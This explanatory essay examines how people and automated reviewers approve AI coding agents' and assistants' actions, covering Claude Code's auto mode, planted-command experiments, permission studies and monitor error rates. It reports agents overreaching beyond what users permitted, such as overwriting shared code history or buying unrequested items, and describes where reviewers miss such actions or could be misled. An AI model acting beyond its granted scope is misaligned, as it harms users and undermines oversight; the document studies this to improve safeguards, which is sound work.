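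Naming automation bias in the law is useful because a company can't simply point to a person who clicked "Approve". But awareness is a weak remedy, since the Revlon approvers could have known all about over-reliance and still believed that one field was enough. The British notices are more specific about what a designer should change. They identify the missing limit, the mixture of blocks and warnings, and the button that dismissed all the warnings.

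Article 14 has stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with an exception for some police, border and asylum work. Separate verification is important, given how rarely the Sydney nurses checked independently even though their hospital's policy required it. If the second person sees the first one's answer before looking at the images, the second check will add little.

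### Approving an agent's batch of actions

An agent's approval prompts can easily bury an error, as the 711 warnings did. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove inactive customers from a mailing list, and it misreads the date and selects 40,000 people instead of 400. Asking the user to approve each deletion would bury the error, and so would showing a scrolling list of names. The agent could instead ask once for approval to remove 40,000 of 41,000 customers. Including the total matters because the user may not remember how long the list is. The $196 billion figure appeared without any such number for comparison.

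The software should calculate that total from the actions themselves, not from the agent's description, which might repeat the misreading. If it cannot calculate the total, it should hold the batch. A hard block could also stop any batch that removes more than half the list, if the user never has a good reason to do that. But if the user sometimes empties and rebuilds the list, the block would stop legitimate changes, and somebody would eventually turn it off.

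In the few batches that need a second approver, the approver should start from the user's request and a fresh count of inactive customers. If they started from the agent's list, they might confirm that all 40,000 names were real customers and approve the batch without checking whether those customers were inactive.

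## Claude Code users and paid testers: what people approve

Until August 2026, new users of Claude Code had to approve most of what the agent did. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that the default settings required approval for every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system, such as `rm`), but not for reading or searching files. Someone who asked for one bug fix might have to approve two edits and two test runs. Anthropic puts the number of decisions at dozens or hundreds a day.

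### How Claude Code users answer prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, put the figure at 93%, so the refusal rate had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, and Claude may have made fewer bad requests as the models improved, but the approval rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

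Users are much more likely to reject a plan, which is Claude's written outline of the work it intends to do. They reject 39% of plans.

Many people have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python, which permit nearly as much. If those are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed practically anything; if they are shares of the rule-writers, about half did. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had either turned on that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

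These settings are clearer evidence of missing review than the approval rate is. Someone who allows every Python command has approved programs that the agent hasn't written yet. That person's catch rate for those programs is zero, however carefully they read the prompts that still appear.

### Does a 97% approval rate prove rubber-stamping?

Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it takes such a high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

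1. Users approve 97% of prompts.
2. A careful reviewer would refuse more than 3% of them.
3. So users approve some requests that a careful reviewer would refuse.
4. They do so because they don't examine the requests.

Anthropic measured the 97% but has not published the share of requests that a careful reviewer would refuse. If 30 of every 1,000 requests were bad, three very different reviewers would have the same approval rate:

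| Reviewer | Bad requests refused, of 30 | Good requests refused, of 970 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches half | 15 | 15 | 97% |
| Refuses at random | 1 | 29 | 97% |

Even if users do approve bad requests, some of them may have read the prompt and still not seen the danger.

The rejection rate for plans shows that Claude Code users are willing to say no, but it supports the argument less than it seems to, because a careful person would refuse fewer commands than plans anyway. People have opinions about how to do a piece of work, and many plan rejections are probably requests for a different approach. A prompt to run the project's tests gives them much less to object to.

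### One dangerous command in a stream of routine ones

A researcher who plants a request already knows that a competent reviewer should refuse it. The catch rate is the share of people who refuse it, and it doesn't depend on how many ordinary requests are dangerous.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. It describes them as professional testers in its article and as developers in a chart caption. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew only that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous, because only the displayed text was false.

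The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Given sampling error alone, the true rate for such people could plausibly be between about 12% and 16%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

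| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the automated reviewer and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The tester would have added about half a percentage point to what the automated reviewer stopped alone. One reason is that their failures were not independent, as with the three people who approved the Revlon payment. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

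People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands that came late in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation, and it resembles the results of the pop-up experiments, in which an ordinary dialog lost about half its effect within twenty repetitions. But Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If the position wasn't random, the people who saw the command late may include more who were clicking quickly from the start.

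The early figure, 17%, is the more surprising one, because it means that five in six testers approved a plainly dangerous command before the session had much time to tire them. Fatigue within the session can therefore explain only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving from other agents, some may not have understood the command, and some may not have cared.

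The testers had little reason to care, since the project wasn't theirs and they could reasonably assume that a research vendor's practice environment was disposable. A developer whose own files are at risk would presumably do better. On the other hand, people often try harder when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were easier to recognize than many real dangers. The size of these effects and their net direction are unknown. Even if having something at stake tripled the catch rate, people would catch about 41% of such commands, less than half as many as the automated reviewer.

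Testing only plainly dangerous commands also favors the software. A model can recognize that a command to wipe a disk is dangerous without any information about the user. The experiment didn't test commands whose danger is harder for a model to recognize and where the user may know better, such as one that deletes an ordinary-looking folder holding the only copy of someone's thesis.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results could mean that 14% of testers read every prompt and the rest read none, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company could find the careful reviewers and send them the serious requests. That wouldn't work in the second case, but adding a second independent reader would nearly double the catch rate, to about 25%.

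Anthropic did not publish how often the testers refused harmless commands either. Without that figure, a catch rate is hard to judge, because a reviewer can catch every harmful command by blocking everything. The company measured its automated reviewer's false blocks separately, on its employees' work. It also had a commercial interest in the results, which it published in the announcement that auto mode would become the default. An outside team could repeat the test fairly cheaply, ideally adding subtler commands and participants' own projects.

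Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It conceded in an earlier post that for someone who carefully approves each action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". The advice and the experiment are compatible if the 13.6% figure reflects how people perform on a stream of routine prompts, rather than how well they can examine one important command.

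### When threats are common

How many threats people catch seems to depend heavily on the setting. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Across more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats, nearly five times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

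About 34% of the commands in the game were threats. The game warned players about them, and the goal was to find them. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of commands that tried to access files outside the task, such as those storing passwords for cloud services.

The command that fooled most players was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7% approved. It runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed the script, but the prompt showed only a familiar name, and most players evidently judged the command by that name. Players missed 52.5% of the attacks that used the three commands of this type, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

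Players also refused many harmless requests. They blocked 45% of requests to clear out a folder of build files, which software regenerates as needed, and 59% of requests to use a company's internal package server. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The players were volunteers in a timed game, so the exact percentages don't carry over to real work. But the game shows people becoming more suspicious of everything, which doesn't make them better at telling harmful requests from safe ones.

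### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied the same problem in visual search, where people look for an object such as a weapon in an X-ray image. They use the term "low-prevalence effect" for people's tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that started this research. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

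It could have two causes. People might become worse at telling a target from a harmless object, or they might become more reluctant to report one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the catch rate, *F* the rate of false refusals, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

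Sensitivity measures how well someone tells bad from good. The criterion measures how much evidence they want before they say "bad". Here is what happens to a reviewer whose sensitivity stays at 2 while the criterion rises:

| Criterion | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% |

The reviewer in the bottom row catches about as little as Anthropic's testers did, with no loss of ability. But these reviewers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured the testers' sensitivity.

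*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rare targets raised people's criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller. Novices and professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably.

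The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Users of coding agents get similar feedback, because each time they approve a command and nothing goes wrong, they learn again that approving is safe.

Danger is rare, and each particular kind of danger is rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A developer may have a rough sense that agents sometimes delete the wrong files but never have seen one try to upload a password.

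The analogy is imperfect because a laptop can obscure a weapon in an X-ray image, whereas an approval prompt stays in plain view until the user answers it. A long command is closer to the X-ray, since the dangerous part may be one option among twenty. If the analogy holds, a design that only makes users warier will also make them refuse more harmless requests, as the game's players did. Making harmful requests look different from harmless ones would raise sensitivity, so it could help users catch more of the harmful ones without refusing more of the harmless ones.

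### False threats at airports

Airports face the low-prevalence effect because hardly any passenger carries a bomb. Many of them use threat image projection, which inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes how these images make threats seem more common, give screeners regular feedback, and let the airport measure each screener's catch rate. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

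Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the inserted threats. That is about the same as the automated reviewer's rate in Anthropic's experiment and more than six times the testers' 13.6%, so the testers' rate is not a fixed limit on human attention. But screening is a screener's whole job. Screeners are trained and certified, expect inserted threats, and can be taken off the machine if they miss too many. A developer answering prompts has none of this and is trying to get other work done.

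Some of the airport's false threats were also too easy to spot. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, about a third seemed unrealistic, for example because a gun appeared to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with bags. A screener who learns to spot badly inserted images will score well without getting better at finding real guns.

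Inserted targets seem to improve detection as well as measure it, within limits. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. Ts appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones and pointed out the T after each answer.

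In a further experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the extra displays contained Ts, students got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a follow-up suggested this was because students tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often. The extra displays made them less likely to overlook a target entirely, but had no clear effect on how often they looked straight at one and failed to recognize it.

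In an agent product, then, planted requests to wipe a disk would mostly teach people to notice requests to wipe a disk. They would do little to help people catch the disguised script in the browser game, and they wouldn't help someone who reads a command and doesn't know what it does. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) gives another reason for caution, since it found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people check each image.

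A company could plant requests as Anthropic did, changing only the displayed text so that clicking "Allow" runs nothing. The software would then reveal the test at once. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, two planted requests a day would raise that share to about one in 50. This would add little work, but some users would resent being tested, and they could easily turn off the prompts.

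The scores would also be too rough to judge individuals quickly. If someone catches three of 20 planted requests, their true catch rate could be from about 3% to 38%. A company would learn something useful about a team of fifty people, or about two versions of a prompt, long before it could tell whether a particular employee was careless.

### Developers who read the code but not the commands

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how closely they check an agent's code and its actions. They recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site in August and September 2026, and kept about a third of the submissions after removing duplicates, suspected bots and people who finished implausibly fast.

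Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write, 64 (61%) often approve at least one type of action without close review. Of the other 97 developers, 65 (67%) do. The difference could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out that careful code reviewers are really less likely to do this.

The 61% includes every developer who often approves at least one of the survey's seven types of action unread. The shares for individual types were lower, ranging from 21% of all developers for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. The researchers point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without study can be reasonable. Doing so is harder to defend when the action is reading sensitive files.

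Wu and colleagues suggest that code is easier to review than commands because it stays on the screen and a developer can return to it. To review a command, the developer has to predict, in the middle of a task, effects that haven't happened yet and may never show up in the code. In support of this, developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types without close review, including destructive commands and access to password files. Perhaps diffs give people a better basis for judging actions, or perhaps people who read diffs tend to review everything closely.

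Developers who knew about the dangers of agents did not approve actions more carefully. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many stories they heard and how many requests they approved. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unread approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. A survey taken at one time can't explain either pattern, but the results give little reason to expect that training about incidents will fix the problem.

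The 3% of Claude Code requests that users refuse are probably mostly cases where the agent is doing the job wrong. When developers in the survey step in while an agent is working, 65% do so because it has misunderstood the task, 54% because it has chosen a poor approach and 51% because it has changed more than they asked. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. If one Claude Code request in 100 were dangerous and users caught 13.6% of those, dangerous requests would account for only about one refusal in 22.

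### What makes people look more closely

In the October 2026 study by Salerno and colleagues, nearly half of the practitioners said they read requests carefully. They may have overstated how carefully they read, since only about one in seven paid testers stopped at a plainly dangerous command, though the testers had less to lose.

About three quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. When they check something specific, it is usually a small part of the prompt, such as the named file (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). These shortcuts are sensible, but they all depend on how the request looks. A command with a harmless name that does what the user expected but also something else would pass them all.

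Under time pressure, people skip the checks they mean to do. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described reading nothing, testing the result and shipping it. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

People are much firmer about what they would never allow. In the survey, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control. But someone who says "never" in a survey may still miss the request when tired after hours of work. Where a user's answer really is "never", the software can block the action without asking. That works only for limits as clear as these, and people don't always set good ones. In an experiment with an everyday assistant, rules that users wrote themselves blocked less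 overreach than case-by-case approval did.

Some designers want the software to learn each user's preferences from past answers instead. Salerno and colleagues warn against this, because a run of approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a considered choice. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a system that learned from them could match their answers 97% of the time by approving everything.

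## Claude Code's auto mode: letting a model handle routine approvals

In auto mode, an automated reviewer answers most of the approval prompts that Claude Code users once answered themselves. It compares each action with written rules and with what the user asked for, and it doesn't learn from users' past answers. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and began making it the default that August.

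### How auto mode judges an action

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code still applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules first. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project, with a few exceptions such as changes to protected files. Developers normally keep earlier versions of project files, so they can inspect those edits later. Everything else, including most shell commands, goes to the reviewer.

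Auto mode keeps narrow allow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, but sets aside rules that would allow almost any program to run, such as one covering every Python command. Many users had written rules that broad, so for them auto mode adds a check on commands that previously ran without one.

The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word answer. If it flags the action, the same model rereads the same information and reasons before deciding.

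In the first version, the reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic wanted to stop the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision, and to keep hostile text in files or web pages from reaching the reviewer. In the terms used for nurses, this is closer to an independent check than a primed one. But if the agent cancels a job by number, a reviewer without this context may have no way to tell whose job it is.

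When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, approval decisions return to the user, and automatic review resumes once the user approves the next request. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions at random, it would block three in a row about once in 16 million tries. Three consecutive blocks therefore suggest a persistent problem, such as an agent pursuing something it shouldn't or a reviewer that lacks information about the project.

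Most safe actions thus require no attention from the user. Many never reach the reviewer, the fast filter clears most of the rest, and after a false block the agent usually has to retry only once. In *Running auto mode in production*, a customer article on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

### Error rates of the first version

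Anthropic tested the first version on three sets of actions. The examples of overreach came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

| Error | Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 10,000 tool calls by employees' agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed | 52 real actions | 6.6% | 17% |
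| Data theft missed | 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower reasoning removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic accepted this to keep the agent working.

The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overreach that people didn't notice, which may be harder for a model to detect too.

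Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and the reviewer missed 12% of them before the changes and 7% after. The earlier 17% figure came from a test that used different actions, so it can't be compared directly with these rates.

A separate test covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. With permission checks switched off, the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720 attempts.

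### Serious harm in flagged sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10.

One scale measured the severity of the harm. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

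These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged manual or auto mode sessions. Suppose it flagged one in 100 manual sessions and three in 100 auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the result. Nothing suggests that auto mode sessions were flagged three times as often, but anything above about 2.6 times would reverse the result.

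Users also chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The grader would have the same effect if it used the reviewer's standard for what users have permitted, because it would miss some of the overreach that the reviewer let through. The experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence because people and auto mode judged identical commands.

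### A thousand actions, ten of them harmful

The table compares how manual approval, auto mode, and a hypothetical version of auto mode that refers doubtful cases to the user would handle 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. Each action would need a person's approval in the old default mode. An action counts as doubtful if the fast filter flags it but the slower reasoning clears it.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that run, of 10 | Questions for the user |
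|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 8.6 | 1,000 |
| Automated review | 1.7 | about 5 |
| Automated review with referral, user as attentive as the paid testers | 1.6 | about 86 |
| Automated review with referral, user who catches everything | 0.7 | about 86 |

Automated review would also block about four of the 990 harmless actions. People would wrongly refuse some too, at an unknown rate.

In the third row, the filter flags about 84 harmless actions and the slower reasoning clears 80 of them, so the user would see about 81 doubtful requests, one of them harmful. At the testers' catch rate, the user would answer about 570 extra questions for each additional harmful action stopped, compared with 78 for a perfectly attentive user. Referral is therefore worth little unless the doubtful group is smaller or people examine those requests much more carefully than routine ones.

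The rates come from different places and aren't strictly comparable:

- The 13.6% catch rate for manual approval comes from plainly dangerous commands planted among paid testers.
- The miss rates for automated review come from the 52 real cases of overreach, which were probably harder to judge.
- The false-block rates come from the 10,000 employee tool calls. If those included file reads, which skip the reviewer, the rate among actions that reach it would be higher.
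- The five questions under automated review assume that three blocks in seven end with a question to the user, as in the illustration of OpenAI's internal use by Trębacz and colleagues.

Still, modest corrections would not close the gap between the first two rows. To match the automated reviewer, a person answering a thousand prompts would have to catch 83% of the harmful actions.

### When the user's permission is unclear

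In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history, which the request doesn't clearly cover. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

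Tests built around such requests produce much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 software operations tasks with deliberately unclear limits. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond those limits. Some were file edits inside the project, which skip the reviewer, but the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it did examine. The researchers present this as a stress test, so the 81% doesn't contradict the 17% from actual work.

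In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested later versions of three products on the same tasks. They then added one sentence to each request stating the limits of what was allowed, such as deleting only the user's own files from one project, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Overreach missed, original request | Overreach missed, limits stated | Harmless actions blocked, original request | Harmless actions blocked, limits stated |
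|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the reviewers got better at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones, rather than just stricter. But the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users will state their limits less completely.

For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor the earlier tool results contained the rule that the action broke, so no reviewer, however capable, could have known it. This supports Wang and colleagues' argument that only the user knows some of the necessary information. But an approval prompt wouldn't necessarily elicit it. For example, a command to cancel a job may show only a number, and the user can't tell from that number whose job it is either.

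Stating the limits at the start seems more promising. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the added sentence, none of the agents attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in paired tests, Claude Code never overreached when given a statement of what the user permitted, but did so at a rate of 17.1% without one.

Using a stronger model as the reviewer did not make up for an unclear request. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more overreach with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to answer in the second stage, which the software treats as a block. Blocking when there is no answer is a sensible fail-safe default, but in a separate set of 224 actions, it also raised the number of permitted actions blocked from 23 to 134.

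### One reviewer for everyone

People who review requests themselves overlook different things at different times. If they all rely on one automated reviewer that misjudges a certain kind of request, it does so for all of them, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it widely. Switching products may not help, because Amazon's coding tool Kiro also uses an Anthropic model as its reviewer, and in the tests by Yang and colleagues, reviewers from three companies had trouble with the same unclear requests.

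But a company can also fix a shared reviewer for everyone at once, as Anthropic did after Apollo's attacks, and it has no such way to fix the approval habits of a thousand people. Users' errors are also less varied than the objection assumes, since 86% of the paid testers approved a plainly dangerous command. I find the objection more convincing for deliberate attacks, where the attacker looks for a common weakness, than for accidents.

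That is a reason to keep protections that don't depend on anyone's judgment. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment got through, and Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

### Whether people lose practice

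People who no longer approve actions may also forget how to judge them. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) collected 132 survey responses and conducted 53 interviews with its own engineers and researchers. One concern was that supervising Claude takes the same technical skills that people may lose by relying on it. If auto mode hands control back after repeated blocks, someone who hasn't followed the work has to take over at a difficult moment.

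Routine prompts are a poor way to practice judgment, however, because nearly all of them concern safe actions. Reading a plan or tracing a failure probably exercises judgment more, and auto mode could leave people more time for both, though they may not use it that way.

People may not realistically be able to keep reading everything their agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even nontechnical staff would need half their week to read all their agents' output.

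The agent may also influence the person's judgment. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a statistical analysis. 86% of the time, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favor. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily wrong. But when a user has just read the agent's case for an action, their approval may be a less independent check than it appears.

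### Keeping some approvals manual

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Some customers Vorwerck interviewed already do this. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode and checks each tool call when a session can change live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their examples don't show how common such care is.

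The advice is easy to forget if following it means switching modes at the right time. An ask rule is more dependable, because it forces a prompt for matching commands while auto mode handles the rest. Users can also tell the agent "don't push", and the reviewer will treat that as a reason to block. A deny rule stays in force, but Anthropic warns that a limit stated in chat can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space.

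### The new defaults and similar products

When auto mode became the default in August 2026, users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some saw a prompt suggesting they switch. Business customers had longer to prepare. In newer versions, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, unless an organization's settings prevent it. If auto mode is unavailable, a Claude Code session starts with manual approval. Anthropic scheduled auto mode to become the default in most Claude apps in late October.

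Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer for Codex caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. They also found that testers could mislead the reviewer, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

Kiro's version, which Amazon released on November 10, is off by default. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, report that users had been approving 97.1% of requests, almost the same rate as in Claude Code. The reviewer can allow an action, block it, or ask the user when it is unsure. In a week of internal use, it referred about 2% of the actions it reviewed to the user and blocked fewer than 1%. At that rate, a user would answer about 20 questions per 1,000 reviewed actions, far fewer than the 81 doubtful cases in the example above. Amazon has not published how many of the referred actions were harmful or how often users refused them.

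## An everyday assistant under three permission schemes

Having an automated reviewer pass doubtful actions to the user helps only if the user refuses the bad ones. In Ting Yan's August 2026 experiment, people approved 46% of the overreaching actions that a model passed to them. None of the participants worked in the software industry, and the agent was an everyday assistant that handled email, travel and payments.

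Yan's paper, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compares this arrangement with approving every action and with writing rules in advance. The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach, even though writing rules lets users think before the agent starts.

### A day of eighteen actions

Yan recruited US residents through a paid testing site and kept data from 113 of the 121 who finished. The participants supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day, in which it sorted their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their trip plans. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. The tasks required 11, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass nobody had asked for. The assistant had no access to real accounts or money.

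One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. A second group of 44 decided only on the actions a model passed to them. Yan had run the model beforehand, so everyone in this group answered the same ten approval prompts, which covered all seven overreach actions and three required ones.

The remaining 35 people first set a rule of "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the required actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, had none of these consequences and ran automatically.

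| | Approved every action | Decided what a model passed on | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Required actions went ahead 94.1% of the time in the first group and 96.9% in the second, and the rule-writers' rate was also high. After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the first group, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. They let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the second group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

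The rules reduced the number of prompts, but writing them took about 31 seconds, which used up most of the time saved. The remaining difference in total time could easily be due to chance. If people kept the same rules for a second, similar day, they might save about 45 seconds compared with approving everything.

The second group's results show a risk in referring doubtful actions to users. The model passed all seven overreach actions on to them. If the software had refused everything the model passed on, it would have blocked all seven, along with three required actions: the airport ride, moving a promotional email to the trash, and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Asking people allowed almost all of those required actions but also let through an average of 3.2 overreach actions per person. The model judged only 18 short, clear descriptions, so it would probably do worse in real use, as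 the automated reviewers in coding products do.

### How "ask" postpones the decision

The 35 rule-writers wrote 140 rules and chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of them. Sixteen people chose it for all four consequences. An "ask" rule blocks nothing by itself, because the user still has to decide whether to allow the action when the prompt appears.

| Rule that applied | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
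|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

People approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, they had approved 133 by hand. Only 15 ran because of careless "allow" rules, which many developers write for their coding agents.

The broad categories explain much of the preference for "ask". Before the simulated day, everyone judged two examples of each consequence. Someone might have been happy for the assistant to pay a small, necessary fee but not to buy an optional extra. "Ask" was a sensible choice for that person because a single rule covered all spending. The rule-writers gave different answers to the two examples in 66 of 140 cases, and they chose "ask" in 53 of those.

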